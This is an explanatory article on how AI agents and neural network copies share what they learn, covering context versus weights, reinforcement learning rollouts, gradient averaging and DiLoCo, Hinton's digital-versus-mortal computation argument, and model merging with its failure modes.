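# How Learning Agents Share Knowledge: Transfer Across Copies and Lifetimes in Neural Networks and Reinforcement Learning

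## What does it mean for one agent's learning to reach another?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them and can improve at a task. Most agents built today run on an artificial neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training stores what the agent learns in those numbers, which a developer can copy in minutes. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has often contrasted this with human learning, which passes between people slowly, through words and example. But some of what an agent learns is never stored in the network's numbers, and many agents cannot use another agent's numbers.

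A coding agent is a language model with access to a command line and an editor. In an example adapted from *cq*, a Mozilla.ai post about coding agents that run into the same problems in isolation, one such agent is investigating why some payments go missing at an online shop. After an hour of reading files and trying patches that fail, it finds the cause. When requests come too fast, the payment service replies with status code 200, which ordinarily means success, but puts an error message in the body of the reply. The shop's program checks only the status code, so it misses the error. The agent adds a check of the body, the tests pass, and the session ends. The next day, a second agent at another company encounters the same fault in another program. Whether it has to repeat that hour of work depends on where the first agent's discovery was stored, if it was stored at all.

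### Weights and context

A neural network's weights are adjustable numbers that set how it turns inputs into outputs. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare them to knobs on a machine. The loss measures the network's error. For each weight, the training program computes how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. The gradient is the full list of these figures, and a gradient step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

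A network with one weight is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the output be $wx$, the desired output $y$, and the loss $L = (wx - y)^2$. With $w = 1$, $x = 2$ and $y = 6$, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The gradient is $2(wx - y)x = -16$, so raising $w$ lowers the loss. The step is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{dL}{dw},$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. With $\eta = 0.05$ the weight becomes 1.8, the output 3.6 and the loss 5.76. Training repeats this many times over many examples.

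A language model takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so the loss is 2.3 if that probability was 0.1 and 0.69 if it was 0.5. Each training step slightly changes a very large number of weights, so after training there is no obvious place in the network to cut out a single lesson about payment services.

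A trained model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while it is in use. It then depends on its context, the text it holds while it works, including instructions, files it has opened and the output of its commands. The discovery about code 200 was in the first agent's context. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) write the model's behaviour as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, the probabilities of its next outputs with weights $\theta$ and context $c$. For a network of fixed design, past experience can change later behaviour only by changing $\theta$ or $c$.

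### Policies, rewards and rollouts

In that expression, $\pi$ stands for a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. A reward is a number that scores how well the agent did. A rollout is a record of one attempt at a task, including the actions taken and usually the reward. Reinforcement learning is training that adjusts a policy to collect more reward.

Software faults suit this kind of training because a test suite can supply the reward. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one language model in two roles, breaking working programs under one prompt and repairing them under another. The reward for a repair is +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The reward for a bug is highest when few repair attempts succeed but at least one does. If a fraction $s$ of the attempts succeed, with $0 < s <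 1$, the reward is $1 - 1.8s$. Both roles use the same weights, so a gradient step from one role immediately changes the weights used by the other. The training raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, by 10.4 points, although it used no issues written by people.

GRPO, a common method for turning rewards into a gradient step, compares attempts at the same task. Mirtaheri and colleagues used it with 16 attempts at a time. If 4 of the 16 pass and a pass is worth 1, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt counts +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The step makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely.

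Learning is on-policy when the rollouts come from the learner's own current policy, and off-policy when they come from a different one. Every gradient step changes the policy, so even an agent's own rollouts from last week are somewhat off-policy. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the code-editor company Cursor turns users' reactions to its Composer model into rewards. Cursor can release a new checkpoint (a saved set of weights) every five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. It reports a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, a smaller-scale model that suggests edits. In the payment case, the first agent's rollout is off-policy for the second agent unless both have the same weights and work from the same context.

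### Three senses of "lifetime"

How long a lesson lasts depends on what counts as the agent's "lifetime", and writers on the subject use that word for at least three different periods.

The shortest lifetime is an episode, meaning one session or a few tries at one task, with fixed weights. The agent keeps what it learns in its context or, in some designs, in an internal state that changes as it acts. A training run is a much longer lifetime, in which learning is stored in the weights. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) test the two separately across successive generations of agents. When a lifetime is an episode, all generations share the same frozen weights and differ only in internal state. When it is a training run, each generation starts again from random weights. Cook and colleagues liken learning in context to gaining knowledge and learning in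 weights to gaining skill. The analogy is useful but loose, since a language model's weights also hold many facts.

A deployment is the period during which someone keeps an agent working, perhaps for months on one code repository. It contains many episodes, and by default nothing carries over from one to the next. Stack Overflow (2026), announcing a knowledge exchange for agents, writes that the context window is "wiped clean" when a session ends. For a lesson to last through the deployment, somebody has to save it as text and put that text back into the context, or update the weights.

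Mirtaheri and colleagues compared these options directly using Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small language model. They gave it 22 issues from one Python library, in five different orders, and scored it on each issue before it could learn anything from that issue. The model solved 13.4% of the issues with fixed weights and no memory, 21.8% with weight updates by GRPO alone, and up to 39.4% with its earlier attempts replayed in the context. Replaying the attempts also reduced the time it spent searching the code, which fits the idea that the model was reusing what it had found out about the library.

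Context did slightly worse than GRPO alone on one set of 44 faulty database queries. The best use of context raised success from 28.5% to 32.7%, while GRPO reached 33.1%. With past attempts in its context, the model often submitted an answer without running a query to check it. A few dozen tasks are also very little training for a network, so the comparison is better evidence about quick learning on the job than about how much weights can eventually hold.

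What a copy inherits depends on where the lesson is stored. A copy is a running instance of a network with the same weights as another instance. If the two agents in the payment case are copies of one model, they share everything the model learned in training, including how to read code and run tests, but the second agent has none of what the first learned during its hour of work. New copies started after the repair would lack it too. A duplicate of the running session would have the lesson, but only because the text in its context was copied along with the weights. If the developer instead trains the model on the successful rollout, every copy made from the new weights starts with whatever the training stored, and copies already running lack it until they get the update.

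Mirtaheri and colleagues consider this separation an advantage because an agent can specialise in one workplace while the base model stays the same for everyone else. The separation also means that the second company gains nothing by default.

### What can pass between agents

An agent can pass on what it has learned in four forms: weights or weight changes, rollouts, outputs to imitate, and written notes. These forms differ in how much the sender and receiver must have in common.

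Copying the weights transfers the most learning. If the second company loads the first agent's retrained weights, its agent becomes a copy, with the payment lesson and everything else that training put in, including anything unwanted. The receiving system must use the same architecture, so that each number has its place, and the company must be able to get the file, which is not possible if the model's developer keeps the weights private. A weight change is smaller, but it requires the two networks to have more in common. It amounts to a list of instructions such as "raise this weight by 0.0003", which work only on a network whose weights are at or near the values from which the training program computed them. The most convenient form is an adapter, a small set of extra weights made to alter one fixed base model. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained adapters of rank 32. For a block of 4,096 by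 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million numbers, such an adapter stores two thin blocks with a total of 262,144 numbers, a sixty-fourth as many, and the agent adds their product to the original block.

Agents can share rollouts even when their networks are quite different. The record contains the first agent's searches, its failed patches, the odd reply from the payment service and the patch that worked. To use it, the receiver must be able to read the same kind of observation and take the same kind of action, and the reward must measure something that the receiver's task also calls for. A log of shell commands, for example, is not much use to an agent that can only click buttons. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) proposes a shared repository where different kinds of agents store such records and retrieve those that may help with their own tasks. A developer can also train the receiver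 on the records, which are then off-policy data. The standard correction uses an importance ratio, which is the probability that the receiver's policy gives an action divided by the probability that the sender's policy gave it. The sender therefore has to supply its probabilities along with its actions.

In distillation, one model, the student, trains to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Nobody needs to score these outputs. If the student copies finished text, the models need only share a language and a task to which the teacher's answers apply. If it matches the teacher's probabilities for every next token, both models should also divide text into the same tokens, or someone has to translate between their vocabularies. Teacher and student can be versions of the same model. In SDPO, a method Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested, the teacher is a slowly updated version of the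 student whose context also includes a successful attempt or, if there is none, feedback on the attempt. The student trains to match the teacher without that help, which should move the lesson from context into weights. This transfer is not automatic. Used alone, SDPO left average success across four environments at 27.1%, slightly below the 28.8% of the model that learned nothing.

Sharing written notes requires the least similarity between the networks. "Check the body of the reply even when the code is 200" would save the second agent most of its hour, whatever model it runs on. But the agents must face similar situations, the second agent must come across the note at the right moment, and the note must still be true. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) observes that methods for sharing memories between agents generally assume the same, similar or cooperative tasks. Notes can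 also vary in scope. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes a method that helps a smaller student with frozen weights by turning a teacher's successful attempts into workflows for whole tasks, examples for parts of tasks, and conventions for calling particular functions. Unlike the payment lesson, a feel for which of forty files to open first probably can't be put in a sentence.

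Real systems combine these routes. Cursor's loop trains one set of weights on records from many running copies and sends those weights back out, so one user's correction can change the model everyone else gets a few hours later. *DuoMem* (2026), a method for agents on small devices, puts short procedural scripts into the student model's context and also trains the student's weights.

### Where the training signal comes from

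Neural networks and reinforcement learning can be used separately or together. A network is a way to store what an agent has learned, and reinforcement learning is a way to get the signal that determines what to store. A program that learns noughts and crosses from wins and losses can keep its knowledge in a table, with one number for each position on the board. A network that sorts photographs can learn from labelled pictures without any reward. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ positions, far too many for a table, so in the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro combined the two in a program that learned the game by reinforcement and stored the results in a network. The coding agents that Wei and colleagues trained also combine them.

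The main contrast is between learning from given examples and learning from rewards for one's own actions. An example contains the right answer, which is the same for every learner. In the payment case, the example would be the finished patch, and training on it would make each of its tokens more probable, even in a model that would never have produced the patch unaided. A reward only scores what the learner did, so it doesn't show whether another action would have been better.

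So a learner that depends on rewards must first succeed by chance. If all 16 of the second agent's attempts at the payment fault fail and earn the same reward, each reward's difference from the average is zero, and GRPO has nothing to learn from. Adding a successful rollout from the first agent would make the rewards differ, but that rollout would be off-policy.

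## Why can copies of one network pool what they learn?

Two copies of one network can pool what they learn without exchanging records or notes. Each copy computes a gradient on its own data, a program averages the gradients, and every copy takes the same step. If the copies started with identical weights, this is the step that a single machine holding all the data would have taken.

### Averaging gradients

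Suppose that $K$ copies share the weights $\theta$, and that copy $k$ has its own batch of examples, on which its average loss is $L_k(\theta)$. If the batches are the same size, the average loss over all the examples is the mean of the $L_k$. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so

$$\nabla\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k(\theta)\right) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla L_k(\theta).$$

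The left side is the gradient that a single machine would compute from all the data, and the right side is the average of the copies' gradients. When the batches differ in size, the average must weight each gradient by its number of examples. The equation holds only if every copy computes its gradient at the same $\theta$.

Suppose the one-weight network again has output $wx$, but this time the loss is half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(wx-y)^2$, so the gradient is $(wx-y)x$. Two copies start at $w = 1$. Copy A trains on the example $x = 1$, $y = 3$, so its output is 1 and its gradient is −2. Copy B trains on $x = 2$, $y = 2$. Its output is already correct, so its gradient is 0. The average gradient is −1, and with a step size of 0.1 both copies move to $w = 1.1$. A single machine averaging over both examples would have computed the same gradient.

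Copy B had nothing to learn from its own example, but an example it never saw has moved its weight, so it now outputs 2.2 instead of 2 on its own. At the next step the gradients are −1.9 and +0.4, and their average shrinks to −0.75. The copies keep moving together until $w = 1.4$, where A's gradient of −1.6 and B's of +1.6 cancel. The total loss on the two examples is then 1.6, the lowest possible for any $w$.

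### What happens when copies train apart

If each copy trains alone until it fits its own example perfectly, copy A ends at $w = 3$ and copy B stays at $w = 1$. Averaging the two weights gives $w = 2$ and a total loss of 2.5, which is worse than the total loss of 2.0 before training, when both copies had $w = 1$.

The average goes wrong because it counts both copies equally. B's example has the larger $x$, so its loss rises four times as fast as A's when $w$ moves away from its best value for that example. Counting B's weight four times gives $(3 + 4 \times 1)/5 = 1.4$, the joint best. Averaging gradients at every step makes this correction automatically, since B's gradient grows four times as fast as A's. With many weights, correcting the average of the weights in this way requires a table with an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too large to compute or send for a network with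 billions of weights.

As a middle course, each copy can take a few steps alone before the program averages the weights and every copy continues from the average. The table below gives the result for this example if the step size stays at 0.1 and the copies repeat this cycle until the averaged weight stops changing.

| Steps alone between averages | Averaged weight | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
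| 2 | 1.46 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 1.98 |
| until each copy has finished | 2.00 | 2.50 |

In this example, a little drift between copies does almost no harm, but a lot of drift ruins the result. Smaller steps reduce the damage because the copies move less far before they are averaged again, and developers usually shrink the step size towards the end of training anyway. Similar data also reduces the damage. A and B have examples that call for very different weights, but if each had thousands of examples from the same mixture, both would move towards nearly the same weights, and their average would be close to the best weights for all the data. Networks that have trained apart for a long time may also store the same skill in different weights, in which case averaging mixes unrelated numbers.

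### Synchronising less often

Ordinary large-scale training averages the copies' gradients at every step. This works well within a single data centre, where fast connections link the chips, but the traffic is hard to carry over long distances. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over optical fibre and estimated that one wavelength of light could carry 52 billion 16-bit values per second over 1,000 km. At that rate, the gradient of a network with a trillion weights would take about 19 seconds to arrive, and the copies would need a new one for every step. Fibres carry many wavelengths at once, which could shorten each transfer, but the delays would still add up over the many steps of a training run.

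In 2017, Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google published federated averaging, an influential method for pooling what copies of a network learn on phones. Each phone trains its copy on its owner's data for a while, then sends the changed weights to a server, while the data stay on the phone. The server averages the weights, giving more influence to phones with more examples, and sends the result out for another round. People use their phones in very different ways, so drift between copies is a serious problem.

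DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, brings the idea to large language models. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes it as a variant of federated averaging for clusters of chips with poor connections between them. Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced it in 2023. Each of $M$ clusters starts from the same weights $\theta$ and trains alone for $H$ steps on its own part of the data, reaching weights $\theta_m$. The clusters then pool their total movement,

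$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta - \theta_m),$$

and treat $\Delta$ as if it were a gradient, taking one "outer" step from the old $\theta$. With an outer step size of 1 and nothing else, this is plain weight averaging. In the one-weight example, A has moved from 1 to 3 and B has stayed put, so $\Delta = -1$ and the new weight is 2. An outer step size of 0.4 would land on 1.4, but nobody could know that in advance, and further rounds would carry the weight on towards 2.

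In practice, DiLoCo's outer step uses momentum, so each step also continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) reports that Douillard and colleagues found that momentum gave much better models than plain averaging. Total traffic falls by a factor of $H$, because the clusters communicate once instead of $H$ times.

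*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measures how synchronising less often affects a language model's perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. With two machines training one model, perplexity was 34.13 when they synchronised at every step, 35.35 at every 128 steps and 36.37 at every 512. With four machines it was 34.12, 33.33 and 35.99. The four machines did better synchronising every 128 steps than at every step, so a difference of a point or so probably has causes other than the copies drifting apart. At every 512 steps, both settings were about two points worse than at every step. Synchronising every 512 steps instead of every 128 cut the traffic between two machines from 94 gigabytes to under 24.

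Drift does little harm over 128 steps because the clusters are so similar. As *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* points out, they usually have the same objective, predicting the next token, and train on separate parts of one dataset. They are much more alike than A and B in the worked example, and more alike than two people's phones.

Later versions spread the traffic out. In Streaming DiLoCo, the clusters divide the weights into fragments and exchange each fragment at a different step, which lowers the peak load on the connection as well as the total. They keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply it a few steps late. They also send each value in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. But every cluster still has to wait for the slowest one.

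The Decoupled DiLoCo Team at Google removed that requirement. Once enough clusters have reported, a central program collects their fragments, waiting briefly for slower clusters if there is time to spare. Clusters that have processed more tokens count for more in the average. If a cluster breaks down, the others continue, and the failed cluster gets the current weights when it returns.

To test this, the team simulated hardware failures on a scale larger than any cluster they had. They assumed that each chip fails about once a year, which means one failure roughly every 13 seconds among 2.4 million chips. A single synchronised system that can drop broken parts and continue would spend 40% of its capacity on useful work, compared with 86% for one divided into 16 independent clusters. The team also trained models on thousands of real chips while imposing simulated failures, and found quality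 comparable to ordinary training on both text and images. The gain comes from letting the clusters hold slightly different weights at any given moment, which makes them only approximate copies of one another.

Reddy tested how approximate the updates can be. Four sites trained copies of a 22,000-weight network and exchanged updates through a hub after every 50 steps. When the hub rounded its updates to 4 bits per value, the final loss rose by 1.8% after 40 rounds and by 86% after 640. The rounding itself did little damage. The loss grew because the hub applied the exact update to its own weights while the sites applied the rounded one, and the differences accumulated. When the hub also applied the rounded update, the penalty disappeared.

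Random transmission errors are harder to deal with because they differ from site to site. In another set of runs, these errors raised the loss by 29% after 640 rounds. Sending every site an exact copy of the weights every ten rounds cut the increase to 0.9%, which is within the noise. So an update can be rough as long as every site applies the same one. The effects of missed rounds also accumulate. When sites missed between a fifth and a quarter of the rounds, the loss rose by about 7% if the gaps were short and 16% if they were long. This is consistent with a copy differing more from the others the longer it is away.

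### Hinton's argument

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton explains that what a network has learned does not depend on any particular machine, because engineers make digital computers so precisely that the same program does the same thing on any of them. This precision takes a lot of energy and careful manufacturing. On the podcast StarTalk (2026), he said that you could save the weights somewhere, destroy all the computers, and build new ones that run the same instructions, and the network would work again.

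People cannot pool what they learn by copying connection strengths, because the strengths in each brain suit its own neurons and would be no use in another person's head. When someone dies, whatever was stored in those connections is lost, except for what others have already learned from that person. People acquire such knowledge only by observing what someone says and does and learning to produce something similar, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

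Hinton thinks engineers could choose to build computers like this too, an approach he calls mortal computation. An analogue chip does arithmetic with physical quantities such as voltages, and it can use very little power if chips don't have to behave identically. A learning procedure would then have to make use of each chip's quirks. The weights it learned would work properly only on that chip, so they would be lost when the chip stopped working.

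Thousands of copies of a digital network can pool what they learn by each studying a different dataset and averaging their weight changes. Hinton gives this as the reason chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. In *Can the brain do weight-sharing?*, a 2023 workshop talk, he concluded that running many copies of one model on different hardware is the main reason digital intelligence is superior to biological intelligence.

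He estimated the difference in an interview with Tom Mitchell for the podcast *Machine Learning*. A sentence carries perhaps 100 bits, he said, and people share about ten bits a second if they are lucky. Copies with a trillion weights share something like a trillion bits every time they exchange gradients. He concluded that they are billions of times better at sharing than people are, but in his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* he wrote "millions of times". A trillion bits against 100 is a ratio of ten billion, so these are evidently rough figures, but the argument would hold even if any of them were off by a factor of a thousand.

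### Bits sent and bits learned

A more serious problem is that the comparison counts the bits the copies send without measuring how much the receivers learn from them.

Suppose a copy has read a million tokens since the last exchange. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token takes at most 17 bits to write down, so the text takes at most 17 million bits. The receiver already has the starting weights, so with the text and the training program it could compute the same update itself. The update therefore contains at most 17 million bits of new information, even if the sender transmits it as a trillion 16-bit numbers. That is 16 trillion bits, or nearly a million for each bit that could be new.

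Hinton's own account of training also suggests that each exchange adds only a tiny fraction as many bits of knowledge as the copies send. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Mounk, he said the largest language models fit trillions of bits of knowledge into about a trillion connections. That knowledge comes from an entire training run. If a run involved 100,000 exchanges and left two trillion bits in the weights, each exchange would have added 20 million bits on average.

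Compression experiments also suggest that copies can do without most of the data they exchange. Reddy trained a language model of 70 million weights from scratch with updates cut to about one bit per value, and the loss was no worse than with exact updates. Adding random noise as strong as the update made no clear difference either. These were single runs that stopped far from the end of training. When the small network was trained to completion, the same one-bit code failed, and about five bits were needed. Updates probably have to be more accurate late in training, when the remaining errors are small. Rough updates did little or no harm in fine-tuning runs on models of up to a billion weights, but those runs were too short to be conclusive.

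Even within a single update, though, some bits matter far more than others, so the number of bits is a poor guide to their importance. In Reddy's format, each block of 32 values shares one number that sets their overall size. Corrupting one in a million of the bits in those shared numbers wrecked the 70-million-weight run, while corrupting one in a hundred of the bits for individual values did no visible harm.

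The length of a spoken message is also a poor guide to how much it teaches. The one-sentence note about code 200 in the payment example is so useful because a listener that can already program needs to be told very little. By contrast, an update learned from rewards may contain very little new information, however many numbers it fills, because a reward is often only a pass or a fail.

Copies exchange gradients instead of text because a gradient saves the receiver the work of learning from the text. If a thousand copies read a million tokens each and share their gradients, every copy can take a step based on a billion tokens, although none has read more than a million. Sending the text would use less bandwidth, but every copy would then have to process the whole billion. Similarly, a student can download a thousand books in a minute but still has to read them one at a time.

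This seems a better basis for Hinton's conclusion than the comparison of bandwidths. The copies gain by studying in parallel, and how much they gain depends on how many there are and how much each one's experience adds to the others'. The gain is much smaller than a factor of billions, and each added copy contributes less. If the copies draw their examples at random from the same data, four times as many copies only halve the random error in the average gradient, and past some point adding more copies hardly changes the step. After that, a developer who wants the network to learn faster needs more steps, or data that contain something new.

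Hinton also told Mitchell that having many copies matters more for agents that work in the real world. A developer can push text through one network very fast, so extra copies are only a convenience. An agent in the real world has to wait for events, such as another agent's reply, and more computing power can't speed those up. Only more copies can gather more experience in the same time. He therefore expects the advantage of sharing to grow as agents take on such work.

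How much a network learns also depends on how much it gets from each experience. Hinton told Mounk that the brain has around a hundred trillion connections and only about two billion seconds in which to use them, so it has to get a lot out of each experience. The largest language models have the opposite problem, with trillions of examples and relatively few connections. He leaves open the possibility that the brain has its own learning procedure that gets more from less experience. Pooling makes up for slow learning by supplying more experience, so it helps only where more experience is available.

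### Can analogue knowledge be copied?

In *Hinton*, a LessWrong post about Hinton's proposal for mortal computers, the pseudonymous writer the gears to ascension (2023) objects to his claim that analogue knowledge dies with its hardware. The writer suggests that engineers could scan a trained analogue chip with the kind of equipment they use to examine ordinary processors, then train a converter to turn the scan into settings for another chip. The new chip would not behave identically, because the old one had learned to exploit its own errors. But it would start close, and further training on the old chip's outputs could remove much of the difference. The writer also finds it odd that Hinton denies anyone could upload a brain, yet recommends moving knowledge between analogue computers by imitating outputs, which is more or less a way to upload one.

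Nobody in this exchange had a trained chip to test, so it remains an argument about what engineers could build, but the objection seems right about copying. A designer who wanted to preserve what a chip had learned could add connections for reading out its internal signals, and a student that can match those signals gets far more information than one that sees only the final answers. People have no such connections, so the comparison with brains is less apt for a chip designed to be copied. A commenter on the post doubted that anyone will want mortal computers unless they cost several orders of magnitude less than digital ones, because being able to duplicate a trained model is so valuable.

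Copying a chip's knowledge once is easier than pooling knowledge between chips continually. Suppose a connection passes signals at full strength on one chip and at 80% on another. A change of 0.4 in its weight on the first chip then has the same effect as a change of 0.5 on the second. An engineer who knew the strength of every connection on both chips could convert the changes before averaging them. But Hinton's reason for using such hardware is to avoid needing this information, and without it each exchange would require another round of scanning or imitation. Digital copies can average their changes directly, as often as the communication link between them allows.

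## Can knowledge be combined when networks have grown apart?

Averaging the weights of two working networks can produce a network that outputs 0 for every input. Suppose network P computes the absolute value of a number $x$ using two hidden units, the intermediate steps between its input and its output. Each unit multiplies $x$ by a weight and applies relu, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The first unit computes relu$(x)$, the second computes relu$(-x)$, and the network adds the results. An input of 3 gives 3 + 0, and an input of −3 gives 0 + 3. Network Q has the same two units in the opposite order, so it also computes $|x|$.

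P's weights into the two units are 1 and −1, and Q's are −1 and 1. Both averages are 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. Uneven blends do less damage. For example, a network a quarter of the way from P to Q has weights 0.5 and −0.5, so it outputs half of $|x|$.

### Permutation symmetry

Reordering the units in a layer never changes a network's output, provided each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. This property, called permutation symmetry, gives every network many equivalent versions. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number at about $10^{3498}$ for a network with three layers of 512 units. Training reaches one version or another depending on the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Two networks trained separately may well learn similar features, but almost never in the same positions.

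The usual measure of the damage is the loss barrier. For networks with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ and similar losses, it is

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le 1} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big),$$

the loss of the worst blend minus the average loss of the originals. Two networks are linearly mode connected if this barrier is close to zero. For P and Q, with squared error measured on the inputs 1 and −1, the barrier is 1. Swapping Q's units back removes it entirely.

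Ainsworth and colleagues looked for such swaps in real networks. One of their methods pairs units that respond similarly to the same inputs, and another pairs units with similar weights. Weights are hard to match perfectly because reordering one layer also rearranges the weights into the next. Their program therefore aligns one layer at a time and repeats until the match stops improving. The whole process takes seconds.

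This removed the barrier between networks that read handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it worked only for very wide networks, which *BUMP* (2026) reports as 16 to 32 times the normal width. On the much larger ImageNet collection, it lowered the barrier by 67%. The method also combined some of the knowledge of networks trained on different data. Ainsworth and colleagues trained two networks on different, lopsided shares of one image collection, and the merged network had a lower loss on the whole collection than either original. But its accuracy was no higher, and a single network trained on all the data did better.

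Language models are harder to align with one another. A transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, carries a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. An engineer could rotate the list, as one rotates the axes of a graph, and adjust the weights in every layer so that the output stays the same. Two models may therefore hold the same feature as different mixtures of numbers, and reordering their units cannot remove this difference.

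Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) allowed for these extra symmetries in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* and found the first paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models. Li and Shen (2026) studied larger models in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. The barrier between two versions of Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, was 4.60 before their weights were matched and 4.75 after. Li and Shen then used gradient steps to adjust the alignment of both models to lower the loss of their blends. The barrier fell to 0.23, so the worst blend's perplexity was about a quarter higher than the originals' instead of a hundred times higher.

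The method kept the barrier low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights but left a much higher one for OLMo-7B, so something besides size matters. It also requires models with compatible architectures and vocabularies. A low barrier shows that blending two models does little harm, but it doesn't show that the blend gains anything from combining them.

### Models with a common base

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose, mostly avoids the alignment problem. When two developers fine-tune the same base model, both versions start with the same features in the same places, and small changes are unlikely to move them. *USA* (2026) explains that such models tend to stay in one connected region of low loss, so a blend of them can also work. However, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) notes that linear mode connectivity sometimes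 fails outside image recognition, and that a loss barrier between two models can indicate that they rely on different attributes of the input.

Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues used this in 2022 to make model soups. A developer usually fine-tunes a model several times with different settings and keeps the best result. A soup instead averages the weights of several of these models, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than one of them. Ainsworth and colleagues report that such averages achieved the best accuracy on ImageNet at the time.

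The ingredients of a soup have all learned the same task. Task arithmetic, from Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues, combines models that have learned different ones. If $\theta_0$ is the base model and $\theta_i$ a model fine-tuned on task $i$, the task vector is the difference between their weights, and the merged model is the base plus a weighted sum of these differences:

$$\tau_i=\theta_i-\theta_0,\qquad \theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\tau_i.$$

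Setting every $\alpha_i$ to $1/n$ gives the plain average. A negative $\alpha_i$ subtracts a task vector, which can remove a skill.

Suppose P is the base model, with two output weights of 1. One specialist learns a slope of 1.2 for positive inputs, so its task vector raises the first output weight by 0.2. Another learns a slope of 1.4 for negative inputs, so its task vector raises the second output weight by 0.4. Adding both task vectors to P keeps both changes in full, while averaging them halves each change. But if the second specialist also learns a slope of 0.8 for positive inputs, its task vector lowers the first weight by 0.2. Adding the task vectors then cancels the two changes to that weight, which is called interference, and the merged model loses what the first specialist learned.

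Many merging methods try to reduce it. TIES, one of the best known, keeps only the largest changes in each task vector. For each weight, it then picks the direction with the greater total change and averages only the changes in that direction.

### How many skills fit into one merge?

The largest set of experiments makes merging look very orderly. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trained specialists in nine areas of mathematics, science and code from base models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They then tested 10,866 merges. For a base model of size $N$, the average loss after merging $k$ specialists closely followed

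$$L_\infty(N)+\frac{A(N)}{k+b},$$

where $b$ is a small constant. Six specialists delivered about 90% of the improvement that came from merging all nine.

The formula arises because each task vector contains a part that the specialists share and a part specific to one of them. Averaging more vectors leaves the shared part unchanged, while the specific parts cancel out at a rate of roughly $1/k$. The curve therefore measures how quickly the merged model stops changing as specialists are added, not how much of each specialist's skill it keeps. In an equal average of nine, each specialist's change is scaled to a ninth of its original size.

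Merging looks much worse when the merged model is compared with each specialist on that specialist's own task. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, drew 25 groups of eight adapters from a public collection for the model Mistral-7B. Only one group stayed within 10% of the original scores after merging, and in about two thirds of the groups the worst-hit task lost more than 30%. The losses varied widely between tasks. When they averaged eight specialists based on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive fell only from 96.0% to 94.5%, but accuracy on a test of what a pronoun refers to fell from 78.9% to 19.7%. Their statistical tests showed that the choice of tasks mattered far more than the merging method.

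There is no fixed number of skills that a merge can hold. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), the average drop in score was 0.056 with two tasks, 0.032 with four and 0.120 with six. The drop may have been smaller with four tasks because some of the interference happened to cancel. Merging even two specialists can fail. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) merged a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist from the Qwen2.5-7B family. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two models scored 84.4% and 81.8% separately, but their merge by task arithmetic scored 22.0%.

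Lee and colleagues could often predict such failures from the weights alone. For each weight, they compute the variance of the specialists' changes. If one specialist raises a weight by 0.3 and the other lowers it by 0.3, the average change is 0 and the variance is 0.09. Their score rises with this variance and with how strongly the merge applies the changes. Seven of their 22 merges performed far worse than the base model. The score flagged five of these and none of the 15 harmless ones, and it then predicted 12 of 14 further merges correctly.

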